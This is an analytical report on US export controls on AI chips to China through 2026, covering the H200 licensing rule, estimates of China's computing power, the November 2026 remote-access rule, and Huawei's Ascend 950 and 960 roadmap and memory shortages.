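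The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. It would now consider licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualified, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia had to certify that American customers would not go short, and its shipments to China could not exceed half of its American sales of the same chip. Buyers had to screen their own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China. Bringing the chips into the United States also let the government collect its 25% as a tariff on imports from Taiwan rather than as a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

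The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that the policy would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get and would be hard to enforce. For example, the laboratory test could confirm what Nvidia was shipping but not who would use the chips a year later.

Beijing hesitated again. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officers had told shipping agents that H200s were not permitted, and two weeks later that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In February Nvidia told investors that it had received licences for small quantities but had not yet earned any revenue from them, and did not know whether China would let the chips in. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power in 2026 left out the H200 orders because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be "in regulatory limbo".

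On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. Kress had taken over after Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, none of it from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which draws on the company's filing.

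### Why Beijing would refuse better chips

Refusing the chips hurt Chinese AI labs, which were short of computing power, but it helped Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, which needed customers. A company that buys Ascend chips gives Huawei money for the next design, reports faults, and has its programmers adapt their software to CANN. Companies have much less reason to do this if they can get H200s. Beijing could therefore accept weaker models for a few years to get a stronger chip industry.

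Dependence on Nvidia also looked risky. Washington had repeatedly cut off chip supplies since 2020, and a lab that built everything around CUDA would have to start again after the next ban. Lutnick made the danger explicit with his remark about addiction, just before the regulator summoned Nvidia.

The security concern is harder to judge. Chinese officials have not published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain any. But the regulator could point to the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, which would require advanced chips to have location verification so that exporters could detect smuggling. A Chinese ministry or military supplier would have good reason to avoid a chip that sent its location to an American company. This is a stronger argument for banning Nvidia chips from sensitive work than for stopping an online shop from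 using them.

McGuire argues instead that refusing the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The sequence fits, since Beijing rejected the H20 in the summer of 2025 and Washington offered the H200 that December. But if Beijing had only been bargaining for a better chip, it would probably have accepted the H200 quickly, and it didn't. Perhaps it was holding out for Blackwell. The conditional approvals in January suggest that Beijing may instead have wanted to ration Nvidia's chips, giving a few large companies enough for their hardest work and keeping the remaining demand for Chinese suppliers.

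China also lost less by refusing the H200 because its companies could rent chips abroad. A company that couldn't import an H200 could still use Nvidia's best chips in a data centre in Malaysia, without reducing Huawei's sales to China's government offices and state companies.

### Did the controls build up Nvidia's rival?

At a technology fair in Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the export controls a failure. He argued that they had given Chinese chip companies the motivation and government support to develop faster, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. On this view, selling Nvidia chips in China would keep Chinese developers on American software and deprive Huawei of revenue.

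McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, replied that Huawei was falling further behind. McGuire estimated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, so they would be equivalent to three million H100s, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the total computing power available to Chinese companies. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest operating in late 2025.

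The three million figure was an assumption about how many H200s Nvidia might sell in China, made before the government published its conditions. The later cap would have made sales on that scale almost impossible. Nvidia would have had to sell six million H200s to American customers first, and McGuire puts its entire 2025 production, of all models, at 4.5 million chips. McGuire also relies on the unsupported 60% figure for the 910C, but the estimate of what the H200s would add doesn't depend on it.

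The disagreement depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips. If it is short of customers, each H200 sold in China replaces some Ascends, and Nvidia's sales slow Huawei down. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, the H200s add to China's total supply of AI chips. McGuire thinks Huawei is short of chips because the equipment and memory controls limit how many it can produce, and the evidence from 2025 mostly supports that. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. Sales in a protected market can pay for new factories and years of work on CANN, and once Chinese programmers have moved to Huawei's software, they may not return to Nvidia's.

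The argument also suited Nvidia, which according to McGuire had earned 20 to 25% of its revenue from China before the controls. The company still grew after losing that market, because customers elsewhere wanted all the chips it could supply. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier.

### China's computing power by source

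ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents combines four sources. The figures below are running totals with 90% ranges, and mostly cover chips acquired by the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
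| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

ChinaTalk appears to have calculated the total's range by adding the four low figures and the four high figures separately. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so if the individual ranges are sound, the total's range should be narrower. If their errors are independent, it would be very roughly 2.2 to 4 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million.

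**Legal imports** are the best-documented source, because Nvidia and its competitors are public companies that report their sales. Estimates still differ, and ChinaTalk counts about 237,500 A800s and H800s, less than a third of the CSIS figure of 790,000. Nearly half of the imported computing power comes from H20s. Together they have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, so the table understates their value for serving models.

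**Chinese-designed chips** are also fairly well documented, though many may have been made with dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of their computing power, with about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, and it obtained enough TSMC dies for all of them. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, is the next largest supplier, with 470,000 much weaker chips that are together equivalent to 70,500 H100s.

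**Smuggling** estimates depend on a few known cases and assumptions about how many remain hidden. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran a simulation that gave 240,000 H100-equivalents before news emerged of one alleged scheme involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, and 312,000 afterwards. Owners may struggle to keep smuggled chips running in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them.

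**Rented computing** is the largest source, and ChinaTalk considers its estimate of it the least certain. Its simulation started from known projects, such as a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle, and then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The estimate depends heavily on this multiplier, which nobody can check, and the four large American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. The range for renting is slightly wider than the range for smuggling in absolute terms, but smuggling is less certain in relative terms, since the top of its range is seven times the bottom, compared with three times for renting.

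ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and data centres abroad. This delay seems unlikely to matter much, because the chips that must communicate quickly with one another can all be in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing only has to send the data and start the job. A reader who made an objection similar to ChinaTalk's thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

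Another reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million, which is close, although the official total may leave out smuggled chips and include older hardware.

### The rule of November 2026

The US government moved to regulate rented computing on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, although the bureau was accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

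For nearly twenty years the bureau had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. The new rule keeps that position but controls the chips that a data centre needs to provide the service. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The owner also needs a licence if a data centre starts serving such customers later.

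"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or three racks of 72 Nvidia B300s each. At 35% of their peak 16-bit rate, 760 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about five months, but would need two and a half years for one the size of GPT-4's. The limit is therefore low enough to obstruct frontier training. It may do less to stop a Chinese company from serving users, because the company could divide them among unconnected data centres.

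The rule leaves several ways for Chinese companies to keep renting. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, without presuming refusal. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so most existing rentals could continue in December. Those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". The rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it also appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States.

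Congress could close that gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. The act would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

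The November rule separately requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but would still need a licence to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company. The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the government never enforced.

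The timing of the rule may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with Huawei. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The department's announcement (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although BIS normally writes export rules itself. Reuters also noted that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meeting Chinese leaders.

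If the bureau refuses most licences, the rule could eventually reduce the source that ChinaTalk estimates provides over a third of China's computing power. Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips for use at home, but it objected strongly to losing access to them abroad. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

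Both ministries accused Washington of departing from understandings between the two governments. But Washington had kept to one part of their trade truce. Earlier that month, it had extended until 10 January 2027 the suspension of its Affiliates Rule, which would apply Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). American officials told CNBC that the Shenzhen talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement and that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

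## 2026: the Ascend 950 and how much computing power Huawei can produce

Chinese AI increasingly depends on what Huawei can make, because Nvidia sells almost nothing in China and Washington is starting to require licenses for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the H100's rate. Epoch AI expects Huawei's total output for the year to equal the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

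### Two versions of one chip

Huawei designed two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, suits prefill, the stage in which a chip processes the user's prompt. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, suits training and decode, the stage in which a chip generates the answer one token at a time. The 950 figures below are Huawei's own, as collected by Tom's Hardware.

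| Property | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | about 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 |
| 4-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | none | 2,000 | 2,000 | none |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 0.7 to 0.8 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

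Each 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C's two dies are about 665 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield, because it could no longer count on TSMC and had to rely on SMIC. At the defect density implied by CSIS's yield figure for the 910B, about 38% of the 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 20% of the larger ones. About 140 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer instead of 80, so one wafer would supply about 27 chips instead of 8. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, but the wafer would still provide about twice as much total computing power. SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, N+3, so the defect rate may be different.

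Huawei needed different memory for the two versions because it couldn't get enough HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced very little HBM at the start of 2026, but it made plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper, slower memory used in phones and laptops. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR. In what appears to be a picture of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Huawei designed the 950's memory itself and has said little about how its suppliers make it.

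A 950PR needs about 280 milliseconds of arithmetic to process a 2,000-token prompt with the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, twice as long as an H100. Reading the weights to produce one token takes 44 milliseconds on a 950PR, 21 on an H100 and 17.5 on a 950DT. An operator can therefore process prompts on 950PRs and pass the stored results to 950DTs, which saves the scarce HBM for producing tokens, where it makes the most difference.

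### Why the 950 can look better than an H100

The 950 has a TPP of 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the 910C and 15,800 for the H100. A company's new chip is rarely weaker on paper than its old one. McGuire sees the drop as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling, and that most or even all of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. Epoch AI's explanation is compatible with that, since Huawei would have had less reason to shrink the dies if SMIC's yield had been good.

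The 950 is still an improvement for some work. It can train in FP8 at 1,000 trillion operations a second. The 910C lacks FP8, and a developer training on it in 16 bits gets about 780 trillion. Huawei also used part of the smaller dies for circuits that support SIMT, the programming model Nvidia built CUDA on. These circuits should make it easier to move programs from Nvidia's chips.

In FP8, which both chips support, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100. The 950's 4-bit rate of 2,000 trillion operations a second is slightly above the H100's 8-bit rate and twice its 16-bit rate, but these comparisons are between different kinds of operation. The 950DT version has more memory, more memory bandwidth and faster links than the H100, so it could well serve some models faster. The 950PR version has less than half the H100's memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI compares it to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000,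 which has the same 4-bit rate and bandwidth as the 950PR.

### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the world's advanced HBM. The US rule of December 2024 cut Chinese chip designers off from these companies' latest HBM. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

Epoch AI estimated how much of that stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed Huawei got 80% of 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Since late 2024, Huawei had made roughly 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If one chip in five failed during packaging, these used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Huawei can't use them in the 950DT, which needs about 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks, because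 the old Samsung stacks supply only about 0.4 TB/s.

CXMT has to replace this supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so wafers started after July 2026 add nothing to that year's output. Accounting for this delay, and treating SemiAnalysis's numbers as year-end rates, cuts Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of its original size.

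CXMT also supplies Huawei's competitors, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others buy more. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT probably makes stacks of 8 memory dies rather than 12, so Epoch AI expects the 950DTs of 2026 to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

Prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

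### How Epoch AI reached 880,000

Epoch AI estimated how many chips of each type the available memory would support, then divided each chip's 8-bit rate by the H100's. For the 910C, it used the 16-bit rates instead.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
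| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, mostly B300s and chips from the new Rubin generation, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The average Nvidia chip is therefore equivalent to 3.9 H100s, nearly seven times as much as the average Huawei chip.

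The number of 950PRs comes from a news report about Huawei's plans. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but that figure was also a plan rather than a count of finished chips.

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI found unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly helped move HBM to China. It treated the extra revenue as sales of smuggled memory at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. In its model, memory smuggled in 2025 leaves enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, raising the estimate from 280,000 to 430,000. Without smuggled memory, Huawei's total would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

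None of this changes the comparison with Nvidia very much. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. Huawei also compares better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, because the 910C and 950DT have a lot of bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. The same 1.5 million chips have as much bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's output on that measure. Huawei's CANN software probably widens the gap again, since it makes the chips' peak rates harder to reach.

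About 43% of Huawei's estimated computing power for 2026 comes from chips with foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during the year. Huawei therefore needs a large increase in Chinese memory production just to match its 2026 output in 2027.

### From too little memory to weaker chips

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would grow to just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The table splits this gap into differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

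| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips would therefore hold it back almost as much as its shortage of memory. These figures leave out the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. Including it would raise Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or from half a percent of Nvidia's output to 2%.

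Huawei's chips are weaker partly because SMIC can't print transistors as densely as TSMC. SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser than N+3, and Epoch AI expects US controls on lithography machines to keep SMIC from going beyond a 5-nanometre equivalent before 2030. In Huawei's earlier roadmap, the Ascend 970 of 2028 was to be four times as fast as the 950. N+4 could provide only a small part of that increase, so Huawei would have to put much more silicon into each package. Nvidia is also moving to bigger packages, and its chips already have about twice the transistor density.

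In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expected the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 quadrillion operations a second, would still be competing with the 950, at 2 quadrillion. It estimated that Huawei would remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The ratios are smaller in other formats, such as FP8, in which the B300 is about 4.5 times as fast.

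McGuire reached similar results in December 2025, finding a gap of about 5 times that would grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. The starting figure is lower because it compares Nvidia's chips with the 910C, which has a higher TPP than the 950. McGuire's central case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026, and a deliberately aggressive case doubled both numbers. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's computing output fell from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

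Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, the same number as in McGuire's aggressive case. Huawei therefore probably made about twice as many chips as McGuire's central case assumed, but it still fell further behind Nvidia in total computing power. The two forecasts of the gap per chip agree, but this is weaker evidence because both use the same companies' published roadmaps.

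More smuggling or faster construction of memory factories would help Huawei but wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, China would start processing 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would already have made more than five times as many in 2028.

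### Systems of 8,192 chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, joins 8,192 chips, more than 20 times as many as CloudMatrix 384. According to Converge Digest, it can perform up to 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, about as many as 4,100 H100s.

In CloudMatrix, all the chips could send data at full speed at once. Huawei can't do this with the thousands of chips in a SuperPoD, so it arranged the network in layers. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighbouring chips have the fastest connections. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

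The design works best when software keeps most of the traffic between neighbours. Mixture-of-experts models may suit it, as they do CloudMatrix. The messages between experts are very small, so how many messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that the company hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the network, such as how much data can cross from one half to the other.

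Building larger systems doesn't give Huawei more chips. McGuire calculates that even with aggressive production Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. Counting systems exaggerates the gap, because one SuperPoD has as many chips as 114 Nvidia racks. Huawei's systems would contain about 4.9 million chips and Nvidia's about 21.6 million. The chip shortage still limits Huawei's largest plans. Its Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which links many SuperPoDs, would need about 524,000 chips to reach its advertised rate of 524 quintillion operations a second. That is nearly half the 950s Epoch AI expects in 2026.

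### Stacking processors

Huawei also hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This fits twice as many transistors of the same size into the same area. Some signals also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the die, which saves time and power.

The factory joins the layers by hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads together without solder. China has experience in packaging chips, and US controls don't cover much of the bonding equipment. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Memory makers use hybrid bonding too, so those sales aren't direct evidence about Huawei.

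Huawei is starting with phone processors, which are small and run cool. For its first stacked chip, in 2026, it reports 54% more transistors per unit area, 41% less power and a 13% higher clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the chip can't achieve the last two gains at once, because Huawei measured the power saving at a lower clock speed and voltage.

AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 12% of the stacks would. A factory could avoid much of this loss by testing dies first and stacking only the good ones. It would still have to cool a processor that uses hundreds of watts, while a phone chip uses about ten.

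Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. It aims for transistor density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, though a stack of older transistors would use more power than a real 1.4-nanometre chip. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack circuits from TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

On 17 September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman David Wang announced that the Ascend 960 would arrive early. According to 凤凰网's *华为汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年Q1发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, also reported that the 960PR's 4-bit rate is double what Huawei had planned. The table uses figures from ServerNews'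 *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian summary of the announcement.

| Chip | Launch | 8-bit rate (quadrillion per second) | 4-bit rate (quadrillion per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
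| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

If Huawei keeps to these dates, the 960DT will be its first chip to match the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100. It will also have almost three times the H100's memory bandwidth. *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) described it as a rival to current Nvidia models. That is fair for memory bandwidth, where the 960DT exceeds the 8 TB/s of Nvidia's B300, but the B300 does 4-bit arithmetic more than three times as fast.

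The new dates change Epoch AI's forecast of the gap per chip. With the 960DT on sale, Rubin's advantage in 4-bit arithmetic would be 8.75 times instead of 17.5, and the 960PR would cut it to 4.4. Epoch AI had also expected Huawei to take until late 2028, with the 970, to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024. The 960PR would match the 4-bit rate Huawei had planned for the 970 at the time of that forecast, which would reduce the lag from about four years to less than three. But it would have less than a third of the B200's memory bandwidth. Most of the improvement is limited to 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. Huawei lowered the 970's planned 8-bit rate from 4 to 3.6 quadrillion operations per second.

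The forecast of total output changes much less. Chips launched in 2027 add nothing to output in 2026. After that, launching the 960DT earlier doesn't help much as long as HBM limits production, because the chip uses three times as much memory as a 96 GB 950DT but has only twice the computing power. The same supply of HBM would therefore provide a third less computing power if Huawei used it in 960DTs instead.

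The 960PR could add more computing power. Its low memory bandwidth suggests that Huawei may again avoid HBM. A million 960PRs in 2028 would roughly double Epoch AI's estimate for that year, to about 2% of Nvidia's output, but SMIC would have to make enough dies. Peddie (2026) welcomed the faster schedule in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, but cautioned that some of the numbers still needed to be confirmed by a data sheet and that supply couldn't keep up.

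Huawei's sales claims are compatible with this shortage. In late September its other rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though he acknowledged that market shares were hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim is plausible because Nvidia had nearly stopped selling there, but for the same reason it doesn't show that customers prefer Ascend. Xu also admitted that Huawei's chips were less powerful than imported ones and that the company couldn't meet Chinese demand. Huawei had been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt but put its wider plans abroad on hold, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

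Morgan Stanley's analysts are more optimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI is. One of them, Charlie Chan, wrote that "the effective gap is narrowing" thanks to better packaging, optical networks and whole systems designed together, as quoted by The Straits Times. Chan was describing the performance of complete systems, which Huawei could improve while still making far fewer chips than Nvidia. The bank also expects Chinese companies to supply about 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. That forecast measures money rather than computing power, and suppliers in a protected market with too few chips can increase revenue by raising prices, as Huawei did with the 950DT.

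### The Horinger data centre

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. The site has about 30% of the computing power that xAI's Colossus in Memphis had in late 2025, when Colossus was the largest data centre operating. McGuire put Colossus at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which do arithmetic at the same rate as H100s.

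Nobody outside Huawei has published a count of the chips. Epoch AI relied on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company statements and estimates of how many chips Huawei had available. Comparing two sites also doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies spread their chips across many data centres and rent others abroad.

Electricity is not the main obstacle at Horinger. Epoch AI expects the site's electrical capacity for computing to double to 351 megawatts by early 2028, but its computing power to grow by only about three quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. It would then have about half the computing power that Colossus had in late 2025.

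## August 2025 to December 2026: Chinese models on Huawei chips, and the distance to the US frontier

The first prominent attempt to train a leading Chinese model on Huawei's chips reportedly failed. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascends but ran into "persistent technical issues", and it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The Financial Times reported this in August 2025, citing three sources, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Even with help from Huawei's engineers, the team couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

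The account rests on anonymous sources. In June, The Information had instead blamed the delay on a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips and said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance (TechNode, 2025). Both accounts may be true, since a company that couldn't get H20s had more reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Why training is harder than serving

In a large training run, thousands of chips work as one machine, so a single failure can stop them all. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, or nearly six years, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every five hours. Engineers must then restart from the last saved copy of the model. If each failure sets the run back an hour, the cluster loses a sixth of its time. If the chips fail five times as often, it loses half.

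Some faults are harder to notice because the chip keeps running after it returns a wrong number, and the error then spreads into the model's weights. Some analysts thought Ascend chips had stability problems and slower connections than Nvidia's, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Huawei's CANN software added to the difficulty. Each operation in a model needs a small program, called a kernel, written for the chip. Nvidia's customers can use kernels that programmers have been improving for years. A lab running a new model design on Ascend chips often has to write its own kernels or wait for Huawei to write them. When training goes wrong, its engineers may not know whether the problem is in the design, the kernel or the chip.

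Chip faults do less harm in inference than in training. An operator runs many separate copies of a finished model, so a broken chip interrupts only one of them. The weights no longer change, so an occasional calculation error may spoil an answer but does not damage the model.

### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

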